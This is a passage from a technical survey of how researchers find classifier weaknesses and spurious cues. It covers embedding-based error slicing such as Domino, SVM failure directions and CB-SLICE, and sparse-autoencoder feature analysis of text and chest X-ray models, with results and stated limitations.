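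Because the additions accumulate, it is also hard to tell which one caused a failure in the third round. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, avoid this by changing a single number inside a generator. They use StyleGAN, an older generator, because diffusion models are slower and don't separate visual properties as well. Gradients through the generator and the classifier show which of StyleGAN's 9,088 channels most affect the classifier's score. The method changes each of these channels separately, and a vision-language model judges whether the resulting change in the picture is relevant to the task.

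Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detected glasses with more than 99 percent accuracy. Among the StyleGAN channels that strongly and repeatedly affected the score, about 65 percent were relevant to glasses for a ResNet-50, compared with 41 percent for a transformer. The ResNet-50 also responded to eyebrow height and clothing, and the transformer to lighting and face width. StyleGAN's channels are not perfectly separate, so changing one can slightly alter other parts of a face.

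Some newer methods need only the model's outputs. *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and collects words that describe them. For "baseball player", these images mostly showed general outdoor-sports scenery. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues use a language model to propose a cue, then generate and edit images to test it. They found that CLIP uses classrooms to recognise teachers, and that the object detector YOLOv8 uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

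Li and colleagues also make the agent test its conclusion on new images, half with the suspected cue and half without. In one case, the agent had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational surroundings. But the highest-scoring new images showed a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation. This check can catch a wrong description only if the generated images vary the cue separately from whatever usually comes with it. If every generated classroom had contained a child playing with the bear, the first explanation would have passed.

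## Grouping a model's errors in an embedding space

A developer who has labelled test images can start looking for weaknesses without making new ones, because the images the classifier got wrong may have something in common. Barlow looked for such patterns by fitting decision trees to a robust network's neurons. Most later tools place the images in an embedding space, where similar images lie close together, and search for regions where mistakes are concentrated.

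Researchers call such a group an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) says that the average loss in a slice must exceed the average over all inputs by a chosen margin, and that the slice should be as coherent as possible so that people can interpret it. Either condition alone is easy to meet. The set of all errors has a very high loss, but its members may share nothing else, and the classifier may do well on a coherent set such as photographs of bees on daisies. The search also needs images kept out of training, because a network often fits its training images almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to group.

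### Domino's mixture model

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. It embeds every image with CLIP. For medical data, the researchers used similar models trained on medical records and their written reports.
2. It divides the images into groups with a mixture model.
3. It chooses a phrase to describe each group.

The mixture model assumes that each group S_j has its own region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. An algorithm adjusts all three to maximise

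Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(z_i | S_j) × P(y_i | S_j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

Here, z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i is its true label and ŷ_i is the classifier's prediction. P(S_j) is the share of images in group j, and γ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bee "hummingbird". It makes the same error on 80 percent of the photographs in a group of bees at feeders, and on 5 percent of those in an equally large group of bees on flowers. The photograph's embedding fits the flower group twice as well as the feeder group. With γ = 0, only the embedding counts, so the photograph belongs to the flower group with a probability of two-thirds. With γ = 1, the classifier's label counts too. The feeder and flower groups get weights of 1 × 0.8 and 2 × 0.05, so the photograph belongs to the feeder group with a probability of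 89 percent. Images with the same kind of error therefore tend to end up in the same group.

To describe a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the phrase for a group of bees at feeders might be "bee".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, made from celebrity photographs, ImageNet, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the group was rare in the training data, in others its labels were often wrong, and in the rest the class was correlated with something else. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known one. Domino identified 36 percent of the known groups, 12 percentage points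 more than earlier methods. On natural images, the first phrase Domino produced was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of case.

So Domino missed almost two-thirds of the weaknesses, even though the researchers knew there was one to find in every case. On the groups caused by correlations, a much simpler baseline that only sorted the images by true and predicted class also beat the mixture model. For example, if a classifier uses sky as evidence of birds, the images it wrongly labels "bird" will mostly show empty sky, so sorting by the type of error already isolates the group.

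Tests with planted weaknesses can also make weaknesses look easier to find than they are. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that models with a single planted weakness are easier cases than more realistic models with several.

### A direction for each class's failures

Instead of forming groups, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, looked for one direction in CLIP's space that separates a class's errors from its correct answers. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with as wide a margin as possible. If x_i is the embedding of image i, and c_i is 1 when the original classifier was right and −1 when it was wrong, the SVM chooses w and b to

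minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − c_i(w · x_i + b))

The first term favours a wide margin, the second penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C balances the two. The value h(x) = w · x + b then ranks the images of the class, and those with the most negative values should be hardest for the original classifier. If the classifier's errors have no common pattern, the SVM can't predict them on held-out images, so the SVM's accuracy on those images indicates how systematic the errors are.

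The direction can also rank captions. Let r be the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and c that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". The method computes

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and selects the caption with the most negative h(d). This isolates what the extra words add. In a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, it picked out white cats on grass as hard. Jain and colleagues then took the test images closest to such captions, whether or not the classifier had got them right, and confirmed that accuracy on them was lower.

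They also tested the method on known weaknesses. In one experiment, a model learned to tell old faces from young ones using photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 percent of the evaluation images but 89 percent of those the SVMs flagged as likely errors. In another, they removed three-quarters of the training images of one subclass from each of 20 broader classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The caption naming the reduced subclass ranked first in 80 percent of the classes. Guessing among the five captions for each class would have been right 20 percent of the time.

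Doubling the training weight of the faces the SVM flagged raised accuracy on young men from 56.8 to 59.0 percent and on old women from 54.2 to 56.8 percent. Doubling the weight of every young man and old woman, which requires gender labels, raised these accuracies to 60.0 and 56.9 percent. The SVM was nearly as useful as the labels, but neither method brought accuracy close to the level of about 90 percent on the other two groups.

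The SVM's single direction per class can't separate several unrelated failures, but Domino's groups can. However, some of Domino's captions for the face model named individual people, such as "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner", while the SVM's captions described general traits.

The method also found a weakness that nobody had planted. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs did worse on chest X-rays taken from front to back, which hospitals often use when a patient is too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38 percent of the images without fluid but 55 percent of the errors on such images. Since the overall error rate was 12.6 percent, the model must have been wrong on about 18 percent of the front-to-back images and 9 percent of the others.

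### Which inputs fail, and what the classifier computed

Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed on those X-rays because it uses the patient's position as a sign of illness. But front-to-back images are also usually less clear, so they may just be harder for the model to classify. The SVM can't distinguish these explanations because it is trained on CLIP's embedding of each image and whether the model's answer was right, not on the model's activations.

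The same is true of Domino, which needs only the classifier's answers and therefore works on models that a company offers online without releasing the weights. If Domino groups photographs of bees at feeders, a developer learns that the classifier often fails on them and that CLIP represents them as similar, but not why the classifier fails. It may have a feeder feature with a large weight for "hummingbird", as in the invented example from the first section, or it may miss the bees because they are small. To find out, the developer has to inspect the classifier's own features or change the photographs and run the classifier again.

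Grouping images by the classifier's own features often finds fewer weaknesses than grouping them by another model's embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino the same. For trained models on natural images, precision at 10 was nearly 15 points higher with CLIP than with the classifier's final-layer activations. BiT, a model trained without text, did as well as CLIP, so in this test the benefit came from using a different, broadly trained model and not from language.

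Jain and colleagues similarly found that an SVM trained on the face model's penultimate layer mostly reproduced the model's confidence. It also predicted that every training image would be classified correctly, including those of old women, because the model had fitted its training data perfectly. Features from an ImageNet network worked almost as well as CLIP's.

A classifier's own feature space can't reveal the difference between two kinds of input if the classifier has lost the information that separates them. Another model's embedding may still reveal it, so a borrowed embedding is most useful for finding what a classifier overlooks. The classifier's own features are most useful for finding spurious cues it relies on, since it has to represent a cue to use it. This probably explains why, in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, the classifier's own activations performed much closer to CLIP's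 on groups caused by correlations.

A borrowed embedding also misses some differences between images. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that embeddings suppress low-level differences such as sensor noise and sharpness. They grouped X-rays by how much coarse and fine detail each contains, without a neural network. The gap in the classifier's AUC between these groups was up to nearly twice the gap between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions. The images came from four collections, so the groups may partly reflect where each X-ray was taken, although performance also varied between groups within a single collection. Embeddings don't always hide such differences, since the X-rays that Jain and colleagues' SVM flagged using CLIP embeddings were visibly blurrier and darker.

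*AIA²* (2026) combines the two sources by joining a borrowed text embedding to the classifier's output probabilities before grouping, so that each group contains similar inputs with similar predictions. This adds information about the classifier's predictions, but not about the features it used to make them.

### Do the groups lead people to the right conclusion?

Before a developer can know what to fix, someone has to describe what a group of images has in common, for example "stop signs in snow", and the description may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are wrong.

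They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs and chose five classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. For each class, they made four groups with Domino, four with another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and four by picking random errors, which gave 60 groups. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each examined 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. They saw the top 20 images in each group, described where they thought the model failed and marked the images that fitted their description. Three students saw each group, so there were 180 descriptions.

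To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that matched it, confirmed up to 40 of them by hand and measured the model's accuracy on those. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the class overall. For 44 descriptions, they couldn't find the required 15 matching photographs, which left 136 descriptions.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
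|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Compared with random errors, both algorithms significantly increased the number of images that fitted the descriptions, but only Domino significantly increased the share of descriptions that were correct. Domino helped, but the check may have favoured it because the check used CLIP and Domino forms its groups in CLIP's space. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were still wrong.

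Descriptions of coherent groups were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of incoherent ones. For the two algorithms, the number of images that fitted a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent overall. Earlier researchers had often treated coherence as a sign that a group was useful.

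Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and so return an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of all bees, and also 10 percent of the 300 bees on yellow flowers. An algorithm could return 20 of those 30 errors as a coherent group. Someone looking at the group might conclude that the classifier is worse at recognizing bees on yellow flowers, although it misses them no more often than bees overall.

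The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the algorithms' groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and all three descriptions differed for 30 percent. This was a small study of students using one model and a fixed display of images, so experts who know their data and can search it might do better. Several students asked to see more images to check their ideas.

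Later tools offer such checks. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool that tries to find every example matching a user's description, including those the model gets right. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users test a hypothesis before deciding whether to keep it. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), users search interactively, and the tool suggests new tests based on the failures found so far. This tool helped users find more errors than an ordinary CLIP search did.

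All four practitioners who compared *HiBug2* (2025) with its predecessor preferred the newer tool on every criterion, including how useful its groups seemed. But as with the Microsoft engineers who tried Barlow, the study didn't test whether their conclusions about the model were right.

### Grouping errors by concept

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, return to the classifier's own representation but make it readable first. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from named concepts. It first looks for the concepts that most affect the answers on misclassified images. If ĉ_i is the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ is the predicted distribution over classes, the score is

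T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) × KL(ŷ with concept i set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i × KL(ŷ with concept i set to 1 ‖ ŷ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution changes. The method then fits a mixture model to the misclassified images, using only the values of the high-scoring concepts. It favours groups whose members share both their true concepts and the model's predictions of them. It then changes each concept again, measures how much this affects an image's membership of its group, and describes the group by the concepts with the largest effect.

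The filter may overlook a concept that the model is confidently wrong about. If the model is 99 percent sure that a concept is present, setting the concept to 1 changes almost nothing, and the effect of setting it to 0 gets a weight of only 1 percent in the score.

The table compares precision at 10 on four datasets with planted weaknesses. GEORGE is an earlier method that groups images by the model's own embeddings. The researchers applied all three methods to the same concept bottleneck models, whose two parts they had trained one after the other.

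| Dataset | Domino (CLIP) | GEORGE (own embedding) | CB-SLICE (own concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE had two advantages here. It groups only errors, while Domino also has to sort correctly classified images. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that grouping only errors probably helps. The models had also learned the planted cues as concepts, such as the background in Waterbirds and the colour red in the digits, so the correct descriptions were already among the possible ones. A developer looking for an unknown cue may have no concept for it.

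The explanations are more specific than those from a borrowed embedding. In Waterbirds, the model correctly classified about 80 percent of land birds on water, so the background alone does not explain why it mistook the others for water birds. In one group of errors, CB-SLICE found that the model had wrongly detected the concept "medium size". About 94 percent of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, including all of those pictured on a lake. The error thus depended on the combination of size and background.

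The method can also distinguish errors in detecting concepts from errors in using correctly detected ones. For blond men without a big nose, the model detected the concepts correctly but still predicted "female". Only about 1.5 percent of the men had this combination of features, compared with 22 percent of the women. More photographs of such men might help, whereas in the bird example the model first has to learn to judge size.

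### Removing the class from the embedding

An image's embedding often reflects its main object more than the surroundings, so grouping images by their embeddings may just separate the classes. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, therefore subtract from each image's embedding the average for its class. If an embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a surroundings part, this leaves mostly the surroundings part. The researchers then reduce the result to ten dimensions with UMAP and group the images with an algorithm that leaves out isolated ones. Finally, they show GPT-5 mini ten images from each group and ask for five words describing what the images share.

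The test used 887 photographs of 93 dog breeds and a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time. The method found nine groups, including dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows, but left 53 percent of the images ungrouped. The classifier's accuracy was 71 percent on one group, which GPT-5 mini described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur.

That group contained only 14 images, so the drop amounts to four errors instead of the usual one or two. At an error rate of 10 percent, four or more errors in 14 images would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. Among nine groups, one such result is not very surprising. The finding is weak evidence that blur is the problem, but it is a reason to collect more blurry photographs of dogs and test the classifier on them.

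The researchers also altered every photograph in one of five ways, such as adding artificial rain or black bars, which lowered accuracy to 38 percent. The method sorted the photographs into three groups that largely followed the type of alteration, which shows that the embeddings capture such conditions. But because every photograph was altered, the test doesn't show that the method can pick out a few altered images among many normal ones.

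Results were weaker on military vehicles. The 289 images were cut from three videos, and the groups largely matched the videos. The classifier scored only 44 percent on one group, which came almost entirely from a low-quality video. GPT-5 mini's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", left out the poor quality. Subtracting the average also works badly when a vehicle always appears in similar surroundings, because the average then includes the surroundings.

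### Starting from a written hypothesis

All these methods form groups first and describe them afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reverse the order in *GH-ESD*, first posted in December 2025 and later revised. They study object detectors, which have to locate each object as well as name it. Grouping whole images suits this task poorly, since a detector may find three bicycles in a photograph and miss a fourth behind a person.

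A language model first suggests conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes regions of the actual images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then judges whether each region fits each hypothesis h. From its scores for the answers "yes" and "no", the method computes

c_h = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

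The method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as c_h rises. In one example, it kept a hypothesis because the detector made more errors the more a dumpster looked like a truck. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. The check includes regions that the detector got right, so it addresses the problem Johnson and colleagues found with samples made up mostly of errors.

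To test for a trend, the method sorts the regions with c_h above 0.5, fits a line to each of many overlapping sets and takes the steepest slope. Taking the steepest of many slopes could let some hypotheses pass by chance, but Zhang and colleagues got almost the same results with a test that required a strong and statistically significant correlation.

For Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, three experts defined 21 types of detection error, and annotators marked the matching regions. Their method's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2*, which labels objects with attributes and searches for combinations of attributes associated with errors. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because they replaced all predictions outside the defined error types with correct ones.

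Most of the performance came from the language model's general knowledge. Suggestions from that knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those based on the images scored only 0.21, though combining the two did better than either. The approach is therefore good at confirming plausible weaknesses, but it could easily miss an error as odd as mistaking an image of a whale with a baseball for a shark.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect precision at 10 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 when they applied it to an ordinary network. The difference may be partly because Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the biased training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare and so harder to find.

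Zhang and colleagues also used one confirmed weakness, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to repair a detector. Further training on all bicycle images raised its average precision (a standard detection score) for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images that matched this description raised it to 33.6. They did not report a run that gave extra weight to random bicycle images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selecting images that matched.

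## Breaking activations into sparse features in text and medical classifiers

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a language model to propose weaknesses, as Zhang and colleagues' method did, or a classifier built from named concepts, as CB-SLICE does. Researchers train it on an existing classifier's activations, without labels, to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a set of thousands. They then have to find out what the features respond to and whether the classifier relies on any that it shouldn't.

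### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z of feature activations, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column d_j of W_dec is a direction in the classifier's feature space, so x̂ is the sum of z_j d_j over all features, plus a constant. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

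‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, λ times the sum of the feature activations, pushes most of them to zero, as the penalty on absolute values did for the weights in Wong and colleagues' sparse layers. Many newer autoencoders instead keep the k highest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

This can separate concepts that neurons mix. Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three things: feeders along the direction (1, 0), wheels along (0, 1) and stripes along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to feeders and stripes, and the second to wheels and stripes. A photograph of stripes has activations (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with all three directions can reconstruct these exactly as either 1 × stripes or 0.6 × feeder + 0.8 × wheel. The sparsity penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours the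 first. This would be wrong if the same activations came from a photograph of a feeder and a wheel without stripes, but if both objects are rare, few photographs will show them together. The method therefore needs more features than the layer has neurons, and it works best when each input contains only a few of them.

### Ranking features by a news classifier's errors

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a BERT model that sorts news articles into "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech". BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the layer they chose outputs 768 numbers for each token. Their autoencoder had 6,144 features, and at most eight could be active for any token. They recorded which articles activated each feature on at least one token.

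To help users decide which features to read, the researchers built a tool, SAEfarer, that ranks them. The user chooses a predicted class p and a true class t, and the tool computes for each feature

score = (articles that activate the feature and have prediction p and true class t) / (all articles that activate the feature)

Either class can also be "any", or "different", which means every class except the other one chosen.

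| Predicted class | True class | What the top features go with |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | Any | Predictions of "Sports", right or wrong |
| Business | Sci/Tech | One particular mistake |
| Business | Different | All wrong predictions of "Business" |
| Any | Different | All mistakes |

Suppose 200 articles activate a feature, and 50 of them are Sci/Tech articles that the model labels "Business", so the feature scores 25 percent. If the model makes this mistake on only 2 percent of all articles, the feature is worth inspecting. But a feature that only two articles activate would score 100 percent if the model made the mistake on both. To avoid this problem, Barlow also counted how many of the model's errors each group contained. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, but users have to discount such cases themselves.

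Many of the published examples are sensible. One feature responded to sports statistics and was associated with correct predictions of "Sports". Others responded to Nintendo consoles, hostages, and emotions in financial news. Another was associated with Sci/Tech articles that the model labelled "Business". However, the ranking for "World" included some features that the researchers describe as spurious or difficult to interpret.

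Five PhD students who work on interpretability each explored the model for 30 minutes and found the rankings helpful overall. Some found features with high error rates where the errors seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each token, so they couldn't tell whether the model or the official label was wrong. Some also found features they couldn't interpret. One student expected the tool to be "limited by the quality of the SAEs" (sparse autoencoders).

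The ranking also counts weak activations as much as strong ones. One feature's strongest activations were all about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. If most of the articles used to calculate a feature's error rate activate it only weakly, the error rate may have little to do with the feature's name.

Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings show only correlations, which don't establish that a feature affects the prediction. They didn't test this by editing articles or switching off features, so the features that correlate with errors are possible but unconfirmed weaknesses.

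### Checking a shortcut by editing the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a way to make such a check on text classifiers. They don't use a sparse autoencoder, and look for shortcuts in the training text instead of the activations. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
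2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The method takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
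5. The method compares the classifier's probability for the pattern's label before and after the edit.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as implication, contradiction or neither. They found ten patterns. Editing confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when this pattern was present, but editing did not confirm that either model used it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a particular classifier has learned it.

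On film reviews and similar texts, the method found strongly predictive words but no shortcuts. None of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier should use words that express an opinion. An edit has to preserve the opinion, so it probably replaces one opinion word with another. The test therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on the exact word, not that it ignores opinion words.

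On a large set of online comments, six of the ten patterns contained words for identity groups, so the method found the kind of bias that Wong and colleagues had seen in Toxic-BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to form balanced groups of comments and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1 percent with hand-assigned identity labels.

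Of 100 edits checked, 94 preserved the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change may exaggerate the effect of each one. The method also can't test a topic or a tone, because nobody can write these as a simple line of code. A sparse autoencoder can suggest such features, as it did with emotions in financial news. A developer could then rewrite articles without the emotion and check whether the model still labels them "Business".

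### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Another way to check a feature is to switch it off inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by using gender or profession.

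The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of each layer, with 64 times as many features as the activation vectors had dimensions. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's output m would change if they set the feature to zero:

effect of feature j = m(x with z_j = 0) − m(x)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used gradients. They combined the gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero to reduce the error that a single gradient can cause, as in the activation atlases.

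A person then inspected the features with large effects and judged which were irrelevant to the profession. The researchers set those features to zero. They call this method SHIFT. In a second version, they then retrained the classifier.

The table shows results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, which should be 50 percent. In the rows marked "chosen with balanced data", the balanced examples were used to decide what to remove, instead of a person's judgment.

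| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

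With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Removing neurons helped much less, even when balanced examples were used to choose them. This is good evidence that the sparse features separated gender from profession better than the neurons did.

This is a favourable case, however, because the classifier had only two classes, the language model was small, and gender is a bias that people already know to look for. SHIFT requires a person to recognise the unwanted cue among the features, though not to name it in advance. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models with a different way of choosing features. It reports similar accuracy to SHIFT with fewer features and much less computing time.

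### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In medical images, the misleading cue may be a treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it may then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recreated an extreme version of this problem. Half of their 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither. They trained a linear classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, an X-ray model they left unchanged. Across the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, each present or absent, the classifier's lowest accuracy was 33.3 percent.

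To find the cause without naming it, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's output, with 12,288 features and 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a model that can read images, to describe each one and score it from 0 to 10. In one prompt, they asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, they asked more generally whether it marked a cue that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung. They counted features that scored at least 8 as spurious and found 24 with the first prompt and 38 with the second.

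Both prompts picked out features for drains that crossed the chest at an angle. The general prompt also picked out features for heart monitor leads, text printed on the X-rays and black image borders.

The researchers then turned these judgements into a direction to avoid. They ranked 600 further X-rays by how strongly the spurious features responded. Within each class, they compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent, and the average difference in RAD-DINO's output gave a direction v. They added other directions along which the pairs of images differed, and a set of eight worked better than one. Finally, they retrained the linear layer with a penalty on its use of these directions. For one direction, a version of the penalty is

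λ × average of [(w · v)(z · v)]²

Here, z is RAD-DINO's output and w is the layer's weight vector. The expression in square brackets is the direction's contribution to the class score, which the penalty pushes towards zero. The classifier stops using the drain, although RAD-DINO still represents it.

The same kind of layer trained on balanced data reached 56.0 percent on its worst group, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded this. The general prompt worked about as well as the one that mentioned tubes, which suggests that a language model can identify a shortcut among sparse features without being told what to look for.

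These results call for caution for three reasons. First, the test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and a small advantage over balanced training is weak evidence that the repair works better. Second, 56 percent is hardly better than guessing between two classes. The repair brought the classifier up to the level of balanced training, but that level is far too low for medical use. Third, the search relied on knowing about the drains beforehand. Computing the directions required no drain labels, but the 600 X-rays and the patients used to choose the settings were both balanced mixtures of patients with and without drains. Someone facing an unknown shortcut couldn't prepare such sets.

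Penalising a direction is also harder when the rest of the network can change. Fel and colleagues penalised one fixed direction on their own version of Waterbirds, in which the background predicted the class perfectly, and the network shifted to encoding the background in another direction. Recomputing the direction during training let the penalty track this shift. Enouen and Galhotra had run into a similar problem when their retrained model replaced deleted concepts with "water".

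### Using sparse features to predict failures

Researchers have used sparse features to explain or remove a classifier's flaws. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead uses them to predict whether CLIP has misclassified a particular image. An autoencoder splits the activations of CLIP's second-to-last layer into 49,152 features. The method averages each feature over the image, keeps the 300 highest values and passes them to a small network that makes the prediction. The network also predicts whether an error is ordinary or was caused by a corrupted image or an attack.

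They first train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, then train the small network on its features, and finally train both together, which adapts the features to predicting failures. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. SuperMentor is an earlier method that learns from the images themselves.

| Basis of the prediction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
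|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations, not split into features | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Sparse features before the last step | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| Sparse features after the last step | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

Sparse features predicted failures better than unsplit activations in all three datasets. But most of the improvement came from the last step, and without it the features did worse than SuperMentor. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations is therefore useful here, but not the best tool available.

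Ma and colleagues also found that 703 of the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images were specific to a class. Among the 1,000 most often active on ordinary errors, 586 were, and more of the features reflected image style or several classes at once. CLIP apparently detects less evidence of the right class when it fails. This helps explain why a prediction is unreliable, but a developer would still need to find out which cue, if any, misled the model.

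Ma and colleagues also tried to correct errors. CLIP had labelled one picture of a truck "automobile", and setting the automobile features to zero changed the label to "truck". For attacks that add a patch to the image, they covered one region after another until the predictor classified the answer as reliable. This corrected 81.2 percent of the failures on ImageNet.

### Do the autoencoders find real features?

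A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without learning features that each correspond to one concept. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reproduced 99.8 percent of the variance in an aircraft classifier's activations. But one feature that responded mostly to landing gear also responded to engines, and none of the eight features the study examined closely matched a single part of an aircraft.

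Nobody knows the correct list of features for a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from a known list. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. As in real models, some features were far more common than others. They tested four types of autoencoder, which explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, while the fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common features.

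This matters when looking for weaknesses, because a flaw that ordinary testing misses probably involves a rare feature. The news and X-ray studies both used the fourth type, which is somewhat reassuring. That type recovered 99.9 percent of the features in the artificial data when all of them were equally common.

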